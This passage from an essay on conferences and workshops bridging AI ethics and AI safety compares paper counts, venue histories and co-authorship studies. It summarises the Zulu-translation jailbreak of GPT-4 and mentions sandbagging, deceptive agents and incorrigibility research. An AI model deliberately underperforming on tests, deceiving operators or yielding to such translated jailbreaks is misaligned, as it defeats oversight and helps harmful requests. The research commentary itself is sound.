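| Safety and alignment | 14 (23%) | 24 (34%) |
| Both | 2 (3%) | 5 (7%) |
| Neither | 30 (50%) | 27 (38%) |
| Total | 60 | 71 |

The number of fairness papers held steady while that of safety papers rose by ten. Several of the new safety papers concern "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, or agents' ability to act alone. These subjects hardly existed in 2023, when few people used agents.

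The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because many titles from 2023 are vague. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* suggests neither fairness nor safety, but its abstract presents the method as a way to align models. Applying the same rule to the 2023 abstracts as well as the titles gives 15 papers on fairness, 20 on safety, six on both and 19 on neither, so safety was already ahead in the first year. Including abstracts would no doubt change how some of the 2024 papers are classified too, so a small drift toward safety is possible. A few placements in both years are debatable, but there is no sign that safety research displaced fairness research.

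The organisers of the first SoLaR workshop set out to mix the two communities, but most authors brought the work they were already doing. Even with the abstracts taken into account, only one paper in ten dealt with both ethics and safety.

### Two papers that combined the concerns

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, by Yong, Menghini and Bach, won the best paper award in 2023. The researchers translated harmful English requests from a standard test into languages with little available training text, such as Zulu, and gave them to GPT-4. The model provided usable help toward the harmful goal 79 percent of the time, which matched or beat the best existing jailbreaks. The rate was much lower for languages with more training text.

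A common fairness complaint is that language models serve speakers of smaller languages poorly. Yong and colleagues showed that this neglect had also become a risk for everyone, since anyone can use an online translator to exploit it. They urged developers to include many more languages in their safety tests. The risk gives companies a reason to do some of this work even if they ignore the fairness argument.

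In *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied the scoring model used in training on human feedback. They examined what it learns when raters disagree for reasons the data do not record, such as different values or instructions. A month earlier, Hadfield-Menell had spoken at Stanford about what happens to people whose interests an objective omits.

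They proved that the standard method implicitly combines the raters' views by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often, on average, it beats the alternatives. In a hypothetical example, 100 people rate answers A, B and C. Fifty-five prefer A, then B, then C, and the other 45 prefer B, then A, then C.

| | Average share of comparisons won by A | By B | By C |
|---|---|---|---|
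| Everyone answers honestly | 77.5% | 72.5% | 0% |
| The 45 pretend that A is the worst | 55% | 72.5% | 22.5% |

If all raters are honest, A beats B in 55 percent of comparisons and C in all of them, so A wins with an average of 77.5 percent. If the 45 percent who prefer B rank A last, A beats C only 55 percent of the time and B wins. Raters therefore have a reason to lie, and a determined minority could steer the model.

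The rule also doesn't account for how much each person cares. Suppose 70 of 100 raters slightly prefer a short answer about paying for university, while the other 30 badly need the grant information that only a longer answer includes. The short answer wins 70 percent of the comparisons, but the longer one could easily have the greater total benefit.

The paper proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that raters disagreed or applied different standards. If some raters judge helpfulness and others judge harmlessness, clear instructions for making a bomb will score very high with the first group and very low with the second. An average hides this split, but a cautious developer who looks at the low end of the range will reject the answer. In experiments with chatbots, the method detected hidden context and significantly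 reduced vulnerability to jailbreaks.

The result matters to both communities because the same missing information causes both problems. Ethics researchers would want to know whose preferences the average has hidden, and safety researchers would want to know when the scoring model is unreliable.

### The ML Safety workshop: building one community

The ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS in December 2022 had a narrower purpose. Its organisers believed it was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to emphasise existential risk and discuss it openly. They divided the subject into four areas:

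- **Robustness:** making systems withstand attacks and unusual situations.
- **Monitoring:** detecting malicious use and unexpected behaviour.
- **Alignment:** building models that represent human values and pursue them safely.
- **Systemic safety:** using machine learning against wider dangers, such as cyberattacks.

The first three closely resemble the headings of Safe ML, but the organisers did not present the event as a meeting with ethics researchers. NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022) lists a panel of three machine learning researchers, Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh.

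The workshop's most unusual feature was its $100,000 in prizes. Half was for the best papers, and half was for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk from AI and engaged with existing arguments for that risk or strategies for reducing it.

The prize was a clever way to recruit people. It gave a student who made image classifiers harder to fool, and who might never have thought about human extinction, a good reason to read the arguments. A fairness researcher working on the same classifiers could enter too, but would have earned nothing extra for explaining who was already being harmed. This was reasonable for a workshop that openly served one community. With a similar budget, SoLaR could have offered a prize for papers that tested one method on a problem from each field, which might have produced more than six such papers.

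### The Pluralistic Alignment workshop: starting from a problem

The Pluralistic Alignment workshop at NeurIPS in December 2024 was organised around a problem instead of a community. A model that serves millions of people has to handle conflicts between their values, such as disagreement over whether it is wrong to eat meat. Earlier that year, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) had distinguished three ways for a model to do this.

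| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Answer about eating meat |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the range of reasonable views | Sets out the main arguments on each side |
| Steerable | Takes on a particular perspective when asked | Answers as a Jain or a cattle farmer might |
| Distributional | Gives answers in the same proportions as a population | Says "yes" 20 percent of the time if 20 percent of people do |

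These types can conflict. A model that matches a population's views would give a minority's answer only occasionally, so most users would never see it. An Overton model would always include that answer if it counted as reasonable, but someone must decide which views are reasonable.

The speakers came from a wider range of disciplines than the ML Safety panel. MINT Lab's *NeurIPS Keynote* describes a talk on the philosophical foundations of the subject by Seth Lazar, who had organised the Stanford workshop. Michael Bernstein, who has a background in human-computer interaction, also gave a keynote (*Keynote Talk*, 2024). The programme also included *Representative Social Choice*, a talk on voting theory, and more than 40 papers. One of these, *PAL* by Chen, Chen and colleagues, was also accepted at SoLaR. It proposed learning a shared map of people's preferences and each person's place on it,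 so that a model could adapt to individuals.

The two workshops took place on the same day, and Maarten Sap helped organise both. Hannah Rose Kirk, who had written about who gets to define "alignment", spoke at SoLaR from 2.20 to 3 p.m., while Melanie Mitchell gave a keynote talk at the other workshop from 2.15 to 3 p.m. Researchers interested in both had to choose, which is common at large conferences but especially unfortunate for events meant to bring people together.

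The series continued with the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop (2026), held in July 2026 in Seoul at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Its organisers invited specialists in AI safety, political philosophy, social science and human-computer interaction. They gave each discipline its own questions, such as definitions for philosophers, disagreement between raters for engineers, and democratic procedures for policy researchers. One topic was what to do when a model represents values that offend some cultural groups.

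This design avoids a weakness of SoLaR, where a paper on stereotypes and a paper on sandbagging can appear side by side without having anything to do with each other. Everyone at a workshop on conflicting values is at least discussing the same subject. But such a workshop also covers less than SoLaR, since stolen models and deceptive agents are largely outside its scope.

### Shared methods and different aims

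However, people can use the same methods for quite different ends. Two researchers who both train models on human feedback have little in common unless they also want similar things from the result.

A developer could stop the Zulu jailbreak by making the model refuse every request in Zulu. The jailbreak rate would fall to zero and the model would pass a safety test, but Zulu speakers could no longer use the chatbot. Yong and colleagues wanted better coverage of these languages, which would help both groups. Because that would be more expensive, a company that cared only about jailbreaks would have no reason to choose it.

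The same objection applies in reverse to pluralistic alignment. In the October 2024 talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) observed that papers on the subject showed little concern with safety. Their main aim was to include more people's perspectives. That is worthwhile, but a model could represent a population's opinions perfectly and still deceive its operators.

In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, a paper for the workshop, Kasirzadeh (2024) warned of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a developer advertises trivial variety while the model follows a single set of values. One example would be a chatbot that lets users choose a formal or casual tone but gives everyone the same view of abortion. Kasirzadeh proposed "value cards" that would record what kind of pluralism a system has, as model cards record a model's test results. The organisers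 of the 2026 workshop invited her to speak.

SoLaR's 2024 panel, on whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more capable, general-purpose models, came closest to a discussion of aims. An ethics researcher might say no because of exploited data workers or the concentration of power, and a safety researcher because nobody knows how to control such a system. They could agree on a pause but disagree about what would justify ending it. Better safeguards against deception might satisfy the safety researcher without improving the data workers' pay.

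The objection is right about aims, but shared methods can achieve more than it suggests. *FairSISA* exists because someone familiar with fairness tests applied them to unlearning, and the hidden context paper shows that one flaw in training can make a model both disregard a minority's preferences and become vulnerable to jailbreaks. Both papers required people who could read both literatures, and a shared technical language makes such people easier to find, even if the two communities disagree on priorities.

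## Two standing conferences: AIES and IASEAI

Unlike SoLaR, two annual conferences with a similar aim have their own chairs, dates and proceedings. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) started in 2018 and has become mainly an AI ethics conference. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has held a conference in Paris each year since 2025. Its president is a safety researcher, but ethics researchers speak at its conferences and sit on its Council.

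### The first AIES

The Association for the Advancement of AI (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) founded AIES. The first edition took place in New Orleans from 1 to 3 February 2018, just before AAAI's main conference. Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei report in *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018) that it sold out, with more than 300 people registered. FAccT began the same month.

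The AAAI/ACM call for papers listed 12 topics. Three belonged to AI safety (value alignment, human-level AI and controlling AI), while only one mentioned fairness. To make it easier for people outside computer science to take part, the organisers let authors publish a one-page abstract in the proceedings and keep the full paper for a journal, since some journals refuse work that has already appeared in conference proceedings.

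Four programme chairs each oversaw one discipline: Francesca Rossi of IBM for AI, Huw Price of Cambridge for philosophy, Gary Marchant of Arizona State for law and Jason Furman of Harvard for jobs (AAAI/ACM, 2018). Price was a founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. None of the four had become known for measuring bias in software.

AIES drew heavily on people involved in the Partnership on AI. Rossi had helped announce the Partnership in 2016. Three of the Partnership's six original outside directors also took part in the conference: Furman; Subbarao Kambhampati, who sat on the steering committee; and Carol Rose of the ACLU, who gave an invited talk on civil rights. The Partnership paid for the $1,000 best paper award.

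Two of the six sponsors, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, worked on catastrophic risks. The others were DeepMind's ethics unit, IBM, the consultancy PwC and Tulane University. The sponsors' money supported students, invited speakers and social events, and reduced the registration fee. The 44-member programme committee included the safety researchers Stuart Russell, Victoria Krakovna and Shahar Avin, but not Moritz Hardt or Solon Barocas, who had started the fairness workshops.

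Safety therefore had a prominent place at the first AIES. The conference opened with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence", although the announcement also listed bias and job losses as topics.

### What people heard in New Orleans

The main programme had 32 talks in eight one-hour sessions, held one after another in the same room. Each session had four ten-minute talks, followed by a 20-minute panel with the authors. On the first morning, the session on bias and fairness began as soon as the one on value alignment ended at 11.15, so anyone who stayed in the room heard both. But the authors on each panel had written about the same theme, so this format never put a fairness researcher and an alignment researcher on the same panel.

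The value alignment session had less to do with long-term safety than its title suggests. One talk was about how a robot can learn social norms for moving around people, and two others were about how machines might take moral values or ethical principles into account. Only Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* was clearly about long-term safety. It examined whether machines that learn what people want would still accept correction.

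In an invited talk, Patrick Lin, who had been at Asilomar, argued that good values might not help an AI system as much as people expect. He was interested in decisions that are neither right nor wrong, including ordinary ones such as where in its lane a self-driving car should drive. A car that moves over to give a lorry more room may leave a cyclist with less. Giving room to either is a good aim, and there may be no consensus on how to weigh the two.

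The fairness session had four papers on detecting or reducing bias, but a later session on transparency and social good included software for classifying gang crimes from incomplete information. Many fairness researchers would have wanted to know who might be wrongly labelled, so AIES sometimes used "social good" differently than they did.

Two papers shared the best paper award. One presented a method for explaining what a learning system is doing. *An AI Race: Rhetoric and Risks*, by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examined the dangers of describing AI development as a race between competitors and discussed more cooperative ways to develop it.

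### How the programme changed

The ninth AIES took place in Malmö, Sweden, from 12 to 14 October 2026. The table compares the 32 talks from 2018 with the first 21 papers in the proceedings from AAAI (2026), which are listed alphabetically by author. It groups them by title alone, and a few placements are debatable.

| Main subject of the title | 2018 | 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Giving machines values, norms or moral judgement | 8 (25%) | 0 |
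| Accidents, control of AI systems, or a race to develop them | 3 (9%) | 1 (5%) |
| Bias, surveillance, worker scoring and other harms to particular groups | 4 (13%) | 7 (33%) |
| Anything else | 17 (53%) | 13 (62%) |

The number of papers in the first two rows fell from 11 of 32 to one of 21. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop. If the share had stayed the same, a random sample of 21 would contain at most one such paper about 0.2 percent of the time. Two other 2026 titles use "safety" or "alignment" in different senses, one about young people in Saudi Arabia and the other about explanations of computer security. Even if both counted, a random sample would contain three or fewer only about 4 percent of the time.

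AIES never had much long-term safety research, so fairness research did not drive it out. Most of the work that disappeared was on machines that reason about morality, a topic that interested philosophers and computer scientists but was not central to either AI safety or fairness research. AIES began largely as a conference on how to build ethical machines, but by 2026 its papers focused more on how companies, employers and governments use existing machines.

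The one safety paper in the 2026 sample, *Who Can Undo the Agent?*, is also close to AI ethics. It treats redress, a common demand of people harmed by automated decisions, as a safety property of AI agents.

The call for papers changed less than the programme. AAAI's call for the 2026 edition has 30 topics, one of them listed twice. Four of them, about 13 percent, mention alignment, control or safety, compared with 25 percent in 2018. The call no longer lists "human-level AI", but it now includes "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made that problem part of the safety agenda in 2016.

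AIES still invites safety researchers, but other parts of its call for papers suit them less well. AIES especially encourages work "grounded in real-world AI deployments and institutional settings", which is difficult for researchers studying systems that have not been built. It lists "critique, resistance, and refusal" as a topic. Authors may also add a statement on how their background affects their research, which is common in parts of the social sciences but unusual in AI safety.

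Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated AIES as purely an ethics venue. Their collection of AI ethics papers consists of 833 from AIES and 937 from FAccT, going back to 2018. This is reasonable for recent years, but it also counts papers from the first AIES, such as Carey's, as ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller were more cautious and classified each paper separately, after grouping AIES with FAccT and a conference on secure machine learning as venues specialising in ethics or safety.

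### How IASEAI began

IASEAI grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Progress towards international cooperation then stalled, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with IASEAI. In May 2024 Russell began chairing a steering committee to set up a civil society body for safe and ethical AI. The association became a legal nonprofit in November 2024 and has since gained more than 2,000 members.

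Russell, its president, and Mark Nitzberg, its interim executive director, both come from the University of California, Berkeley. The Council, which develops the association's policies and advises on strategy, is more mixed. Its Community Committee includes Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Rossi, who had chaired the AI part of the first AIES. Helen McElhinney of CDAC Network, also a member of the committee, was due to lead a working group on people's right to know when an AI system is influencing decisions about them, a question accountability researchers have worked on for years.

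Some of IASEAI's funding has come from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), published five days before the first conference, lists a recommended grant of $1.85 million for general support. A second page with the same title (Future of Life Institute, 2026) lists another $1.95 million, bringing the total to $3.8 million.

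Mitchell, who publicly criticised the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause, now sits on the Council and helps to guide an association that the institute funds. Neither side had to accept this much contact, though it doesn't show that they have settled their differences.

IASEAI's stated mission is to ensure that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". The goal of a guarantee suits researchers who hope to prove that a system has a certain property. It works less well for ethics, because someone has to define ethical behaviour before anyone can guarantee it. Both communities can more easily support the association's other aim, enforceable rules that go beyond industry self-regulation.

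### The first conference in Paris

IASEAI held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An international AI summit in Paris followed a few days later. Attendance was free but by invitation. According to Civic Tech Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, people could apply with a statement of interest or propose a talk or poster. The hosts still chose who attended, but the conference was more open than Asilomar.

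CDAC Network says the event drew thousands of participants. That figure probably includes people who watched online, since just over 800 researchers attended the second conference, according to a press report.

The programme had more than 40 talks. Most of the best-known speakers were safety researchers or shared their concerns. *The path to safe, ethical AI*, published by SRI, a research institute at the University of Toronto, mentions Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, who had helped develop the idea of regulatory markets. Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind, also spoke. Mitchell and Kate Crawford were the most prominent speakers from AI ethics. ICT4Peace, a foundation whose staff took part, singled out Crawford's session with the journalist Maria Ressa as very interesting.

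Russell opened by warning that humanity could have safe and ethical AI or no AI at all, but was pursuing a third option. He compared this to putting the whole human race on an aeroplane that must stay in the air forever, without any safety standards. *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*, by the consultancy Forrester, reported the same "existential urgency" among speakers as different as Hinton, Dragan and Mitchell. That describes a mood rather than a common position, because people can feel the same urgency about different dangers.

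Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn described a better sign of mixing in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*. She thought the safety discussions at the week's side events, including IASEAI's, had engaged seriously with present harms instead of staying with hypothetical risks.

The conference ended with a ten-point call to action. CAIP's *IASEAI '25* (2025), by a participant from an American advocacy group, describes it as a set of priorities for policymakers, researchers and industry. It called for global cooperation, binding safety standards and more public money for research. Researchers on bias and on loss of control could sign such a list equally easily, but like the Asilomar principles, it leaves them free to disagree about which standards should come first. Unlike those principles, though, binding standards would require something of companies.

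### The second conference and its proceedings

The second conference took place at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in February 2026. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Bengio and Hinton spoke again.

Some participants clearly worked on both AI ethics and AI safety. The German research centre DFKI sent several people. Its *IASEAI2026 conference interdisciplinary collaboration for safe and trustworthy AI* introduces the event with loan decisions, news feeds and policing, all standard subjects in AI ethics. But the system its researchers presented is called GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment, and "containment" is a term from AI safety. A workshop on 26 February, AIMII, covered AI, manipulation and the integrity of information. This subject is relevant to both communities because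 a system that can manipulate voters could also manipulate the people supervising it.

Participants also discussed international "red lines" for AI. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* links them to human rights as well as safety. The red lines Access Now had wanted mainly concerned biometric surveillance, while a safety researcher would be more likely to start with systems that can copy themselves or escape control. The two lists are compatible, but a government negotiating a treaty would probably accept only a few items from either.

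IASEAI also has formal proceedings, which AAAI Press produced, so AAAI's website carries the papers of both conferences. One article in the 2026 volume begins on page 650. This makes IASEAI a substantial venue for papers as well as speeches.

### Separate tracks

In that article, Roytburg and Miller criticise calls for papers, including IASEAI's, for keeping safety and ethics in separate tracks. They propose joint tracks instead. To its credit, IASEAI published the criticism in July 2026, though that does not mean it has adopted the proposal.

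A paper's track usually determines who reviews it and who hears the talk. Suppose a researcher finds that software for monitoring AI agents raises more false alarms when customers write in a minority dialect. Safety-track reviewers might ask whether the monitor catches dangerous actions and treat the dialect as a side issue, while ethics-track reviewers might want interviews with the customers. Either group could reject the paper for lacking what its own field expects, even though the finding matters to both fields.

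A joint track could give each paper one reviewer from each field, but the author would then have to satisfy two sets of standards, which might make acceptance harder. Joint review would also work badly for specialised papers, since a sociologist cannot check a proof about incorrigibility and a mathematician may be a poor judge of interviews. It is probably best to keep specialised tracks and add a joint one for papers that need it.

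Changing the order of the timetable is an easier remedy. The first AIES also scheduled value alignment and bias separately, but it had only one room. The first IASEAI conference had tracks on subjects including global coordination, safety engineering, disinformation, interpretability and alignment. Most of these are closer to safety than to ethics, and a larger programme makes it easier for people to attend only talks in their own field.

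### Chairs, money and other places to publish

AIES chooses its programme chairs from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy. This guarantees a mix of disciplines but not a mix of ethics and safety researchers, because a computer scientist or a philosopher may work on either bias or alignment. The four programme chairs in 2026 included the bias researcher Aylin Caliskan and Matthew Liao. Liao and Virginia Dignum, a general chair, had both served on the first programme committee, but the conference's subject matter had changed since then.

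IASEAI has a president and a standing Council, who can keep inviting a community that would not otherwise come in large numbers. AIES cannot easily do this because its papers depend on who submits. But IASEAI's balance between ethics and safety researchers depends on a few appointments. If Mitchell and the other ethics researchers left the Council, a rotation of chairs would not bring their field back.

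AIES reviewers could see authors' names in 2018, but in 2026 reviewers and authors were not supposed to know each other's identities. This protects an unknown author from a reviewer who prefers familiar names. It does less for an author whose reviewer belongs to the other community, because terms such as "scalable oversight" or "positionality" reveal whether a paper comes from safety or ethics.

The history of AIES suggests that sponsors have limited influence over what researchers submit. Two groups concerned with catastrophic risk helped pay for the first edition, yet work on such risks did not become common there. More recent sponsors include the US National Science Foundation, Google, IBM and Lenovo, according to *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* on Kris Yotam's wiki. But a sponsor that helps cover travel and receptions has less power than one that supports an entire organisation.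 Losing a $1.95 million grant would probably affect IASEAI much more than losing one sponsor would affect AIES.

The two communities also had different alternatives to AIES. Ethics researchers could choose FAccT from the beginning, while safety researchers relied more on preprints and blog posts. AAAI itself has since added another option for safety researchers. Its *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* invited papers for the main 2026 conference, with a deadline in August 2025. Safety researchers who might once have considered AIES can now submit to a track whose reviewers are more likely to know the subject.

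IASEAI has the opposite problem. A fairness researcher with a good paper can already choose between two established conferences, and publishing at either is likely to count for more with a hiring committee than publishing in a young association's proceedings. IASEAI's main attraction for such a researcher is probably its audience, which includes officials and prominent safety researchers who seldom attend FAccT.

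## Why mixed forums drifted toward one research community

AIES gave safety researchers a prominent place in 2018 and then became an ethics conference. This shift was unusual because most mixed forums leaned toward one community from the start. Drift and an initial lean can have different causes, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Drift and lean

In the table, "leaned" describes a forum's balance when it began and "drifted" describes a later change. Several of these judgements are debatable.

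| Forum | Convener (main funders, where known) | Participants | Scope | Main product | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, from 2016 | Researchers at five technology companies (companies and foundations) | 18 ethics and rights groups and 4 safety groups by late 2017 | Almost any social question about AI | Reports, guidance, an incident database | Leaned toward ethics, then drifted toward industry practice |
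| Asilomar, 2017 | Future of Life Institute (Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and others) | Many safety researchers, few from ethics | Present and future AI | 23 principles | Leaned toward safety |
| Oxford, 2017 | Institutes in Oxford and Cambridge | Safety and security specialists | Deliberate misuse | Report on malicious use | Leaned toward safety |
| Long Beach, 2017 | Future of Life Institute and two partners | Safety researchers and philosophers | Whose values AI should follow | None that lasted | Leaned toward safety |
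| AIES, from 2018 | AAAI and ACM (early sponsors included IBM and the Future of Life Institute) | Computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers, social scientists | AI, ethics and society | Annual proceedings | Drifted toward ethics |
| NeurIPS ethics workshop, 2018 | Nine researchers | Mostly fairness and accountability researchers | Ethics and governance | Short papers | Leaned toward ethics |
| San Francisco, 2019 | Much the same network as in Oxford | Both communities, with security and policy specialists | Claims that outsiders can check | Report with ten recommendations | Roughly balanced |
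| Safe ML, 2019 | Machine learning researchers | Mostly robustness researchers | Specification, robustness, assurance | 35 papers | Leaned toward safety |
| Minding the Gap, 2019 | Computer scientists and an anthropologist, among others | Fairness researchers, social scientists, campaigners | How fairness, ethics and safety fit together | Panel discussions | Leaned toward ethics |
| Stanford, 2023 | Two Stanford centres and the MINT Lab | Mostly people sympathetic to social approaches | Sociotechnical safety | Workshop report | Leaned toward ethics |
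| SoLaR, 2023 to 2025 | Researchers from both communities | Both communities | Responsible language models | 131 papers in two years | Roughly balanced, perhaps with a slight drift toward safety |
| IASEAI, from 2025 | Stuart Russell and a steering committee (partly the Future of Life Institute) | Both communities, with safety researchers most prominent | Safe and ethical AI | Proceedings, a call to action | Leaned toward safety |

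Of the twelve forums, five leaned toward safety at the start and four toward ethics, so neither community was always joining the other's forum. Eight met only once, so they could not drift.

Of the four forums that continued, only AIES clearly moved toward one of the two research communities. The Partnership changed at least as much, but it moved toward the needs of companies. SoLaR's apparent shift may come from vague titles in its first year.

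IASEAI has held only two conferences, too few to establish a trend. Jessica Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, found mainly through the 2026 conference, and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Interviewees liked having the conference but thought it still reflected safety more than ethics. One who works on governance said "the safety groups have money and presence". Another thought the attempts to connect the fields were superficial.

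### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure how separate the two fields are. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI or machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or safety. They kept a paper if it contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and a language model classified it as ethics or safety research. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

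Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as safety if it used only safety terms, ethics if it used only ethics terms, and mixed if it used both. They labeled each author based on all of that author's papers combined. For the network, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

The main measure is homophily, the share of links that join authors in the same community. Suppose a network has ten links. Five join pairs of safety researchers, three join pairs of ethics researchers, and two join a safety researcher with an ethics researcher. Eight of the ten links stay within a community, so homophily is 80 percent.

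The share of links within a field is lower when each community is counted separately, because a link between the fields is included in both communities' totals. Of the seven links that involve safety researchers, five (71 percent) are with other safety researchers. For ethics researchers, the share is three of five, or 60 percent.

In the actual co-authorship network, homophily was 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. About one in six links crossed between the fields, compared with the roughly half that would have crossed if these authors had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

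However, the headline figure seems to cover only part of the network. For every link between the fields, the safety figure implies 2.77 links within safety (0.735 divided by 0.265), and the ethics figure implies 2.14 within ethics. The overall figure is then

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1 percent,

which matches the published number. The calculation therefore had only two groups, although half of the authors in the network were mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe these links as joining authors who focus exclusively on one field, so they probably left out every link to a mixed author.

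If the small network also had ten links to mixed authors, its homophily would still be 80 percent because it leaves out those links, but only 8 of its 20 links would join two specialists in the same field. More than four out of five collaborations between specialists stay within one field, but this is probably not true of collaborations among all authors.

### Half of the authors are mixed

Under the keyword method, someone with one paper on detecting hate speech and another on jailbreaks can count as a mixed author without knowing anybody in either community. The 2,328 mixed authors, 51 percent of the total, are therefore weak evidence that the divide is exaggerated.

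Of the 6,442 papers, 44.6 percent are pure safety and 45.9 percent pure ethics. If an author's two papers were picked at random, both would be pure safety about 20 percent of the time and both pure ethics about 21 percent of the time. The author would count as mixed in the other 59 percent of cases, and an author with more papers would be even more likely to. So 51 percent is less mixing than random choice would produce, and it is compatible with a deep divide.

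### Chains and brokers

Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors. A researcher is one step from her co-authors, two steps from their co-authors, and so on. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were connected within five steps. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5 percent.

The gap between same-field and cross-field pairs is weaker evidence of a divide than it looks. Only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, compared with 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. This suggests that ethics researchers are poorly connected to one another as well as to safety researchers. At seven steps, the difference between same-field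 and cross-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

Their claim that contact depends on a few people is weaker still. They found that 88.1 percent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. (The abstract gives this as 5 percent of papers, but the measurement is of authors.) With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was 86.4 percent. Most short chains in this network run through a few prolific people whatever labels the authors have, so very little of the 88.1 percent has to do with safety and ethics.

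When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from their analysis, homophily rose from 83.1 to 90.7 percent. This is better evidence, and it suggests that well-connected authors account for more than their share of the links between the two communities.

Co-authorship data do not measure what a forum does, because two people can meet at a workshop, change each other's minds and never write a paper together. The data begin in 2020, when seven of the twelve forums were already over. They also leave out policy reports, preprints and papers from workshops without formal proceedings, which make up nearly everything those seven produced. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. That is plausible, but a co-authorship network cannot show what the barriers are.

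### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four modes of contact between AI ethics and AI safety, based on how directly a piece of work deals with the other field's arguments (engagement) and how far it combines the concerns of both fields (integration). They applied the scheme to papers, so placing forums in it is a matter of judgement.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Forums |
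|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | None |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Oxford, the NeurIPS ethics workshop, AIES in recent years |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High, at least on the surface | Partnership on AI, Asilomar, Long Beach, Safe ML, SoLaR, IASEAI |
| Critical bridging | High | High | San Francisco, Minding the Gap, Stanford |

Compartmentalized coexistence is the most common mode among the forums. It includes parallel panels that avoid the hard questions and projects in which one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment. The Partnership's working groups fit this description closely, as does an Asilomar principle that two people could sign for nearly opposite reasons.

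This mode lets a broad coalition present a united front to governments without first settling its disagreements. The AI Incident Database works well because each organisation can apply its own labels to the same list. The drawback is that nobody takes responsibility for problems that lie between the fields, and each field rediscovers what the other already knows.

Classifying these forums as critical bridging is fairly generous. The San Francisco group identified a concern that both communities shared about promises outsiders cannot check. The audience at Stanford directly challenged speakers on whose views a consultation leaves out. Minding the Gap addressed the right question but included almost no safety researchers.

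No forum fits the category of radical confrontation, in which people try to discredit the other side. Such attempts have appeared mostly in open letters and articles, probably because people who think a field is worthless seldom agree to attend a two-day event with its researchers.

Confrontation was also rare among the papers. Using a language model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 72 cases of coexistence and only 32 of confrontation, in addition to the 59 bridging papers. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, while safety papers were about twice as likely to coexist with it. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

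These scores are rough. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, which is a lenient way to check a model, and agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62.

About 31 percent of the 59 bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging papers dealt with robustness to attacks, but a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Safe ML was full of papers on robustness to attacks, which probably helps explain why few fairness researchers came.

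### How the safety community sustains itself

Much of what keeps the communities apart happens outside conferences. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the safety community develops and maintains itself. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and trace its origins to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk.

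They examined four activities that sustain the community and support one another: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. In their example, a computer science student joins a club, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds forums that discuss the future of AI. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings.

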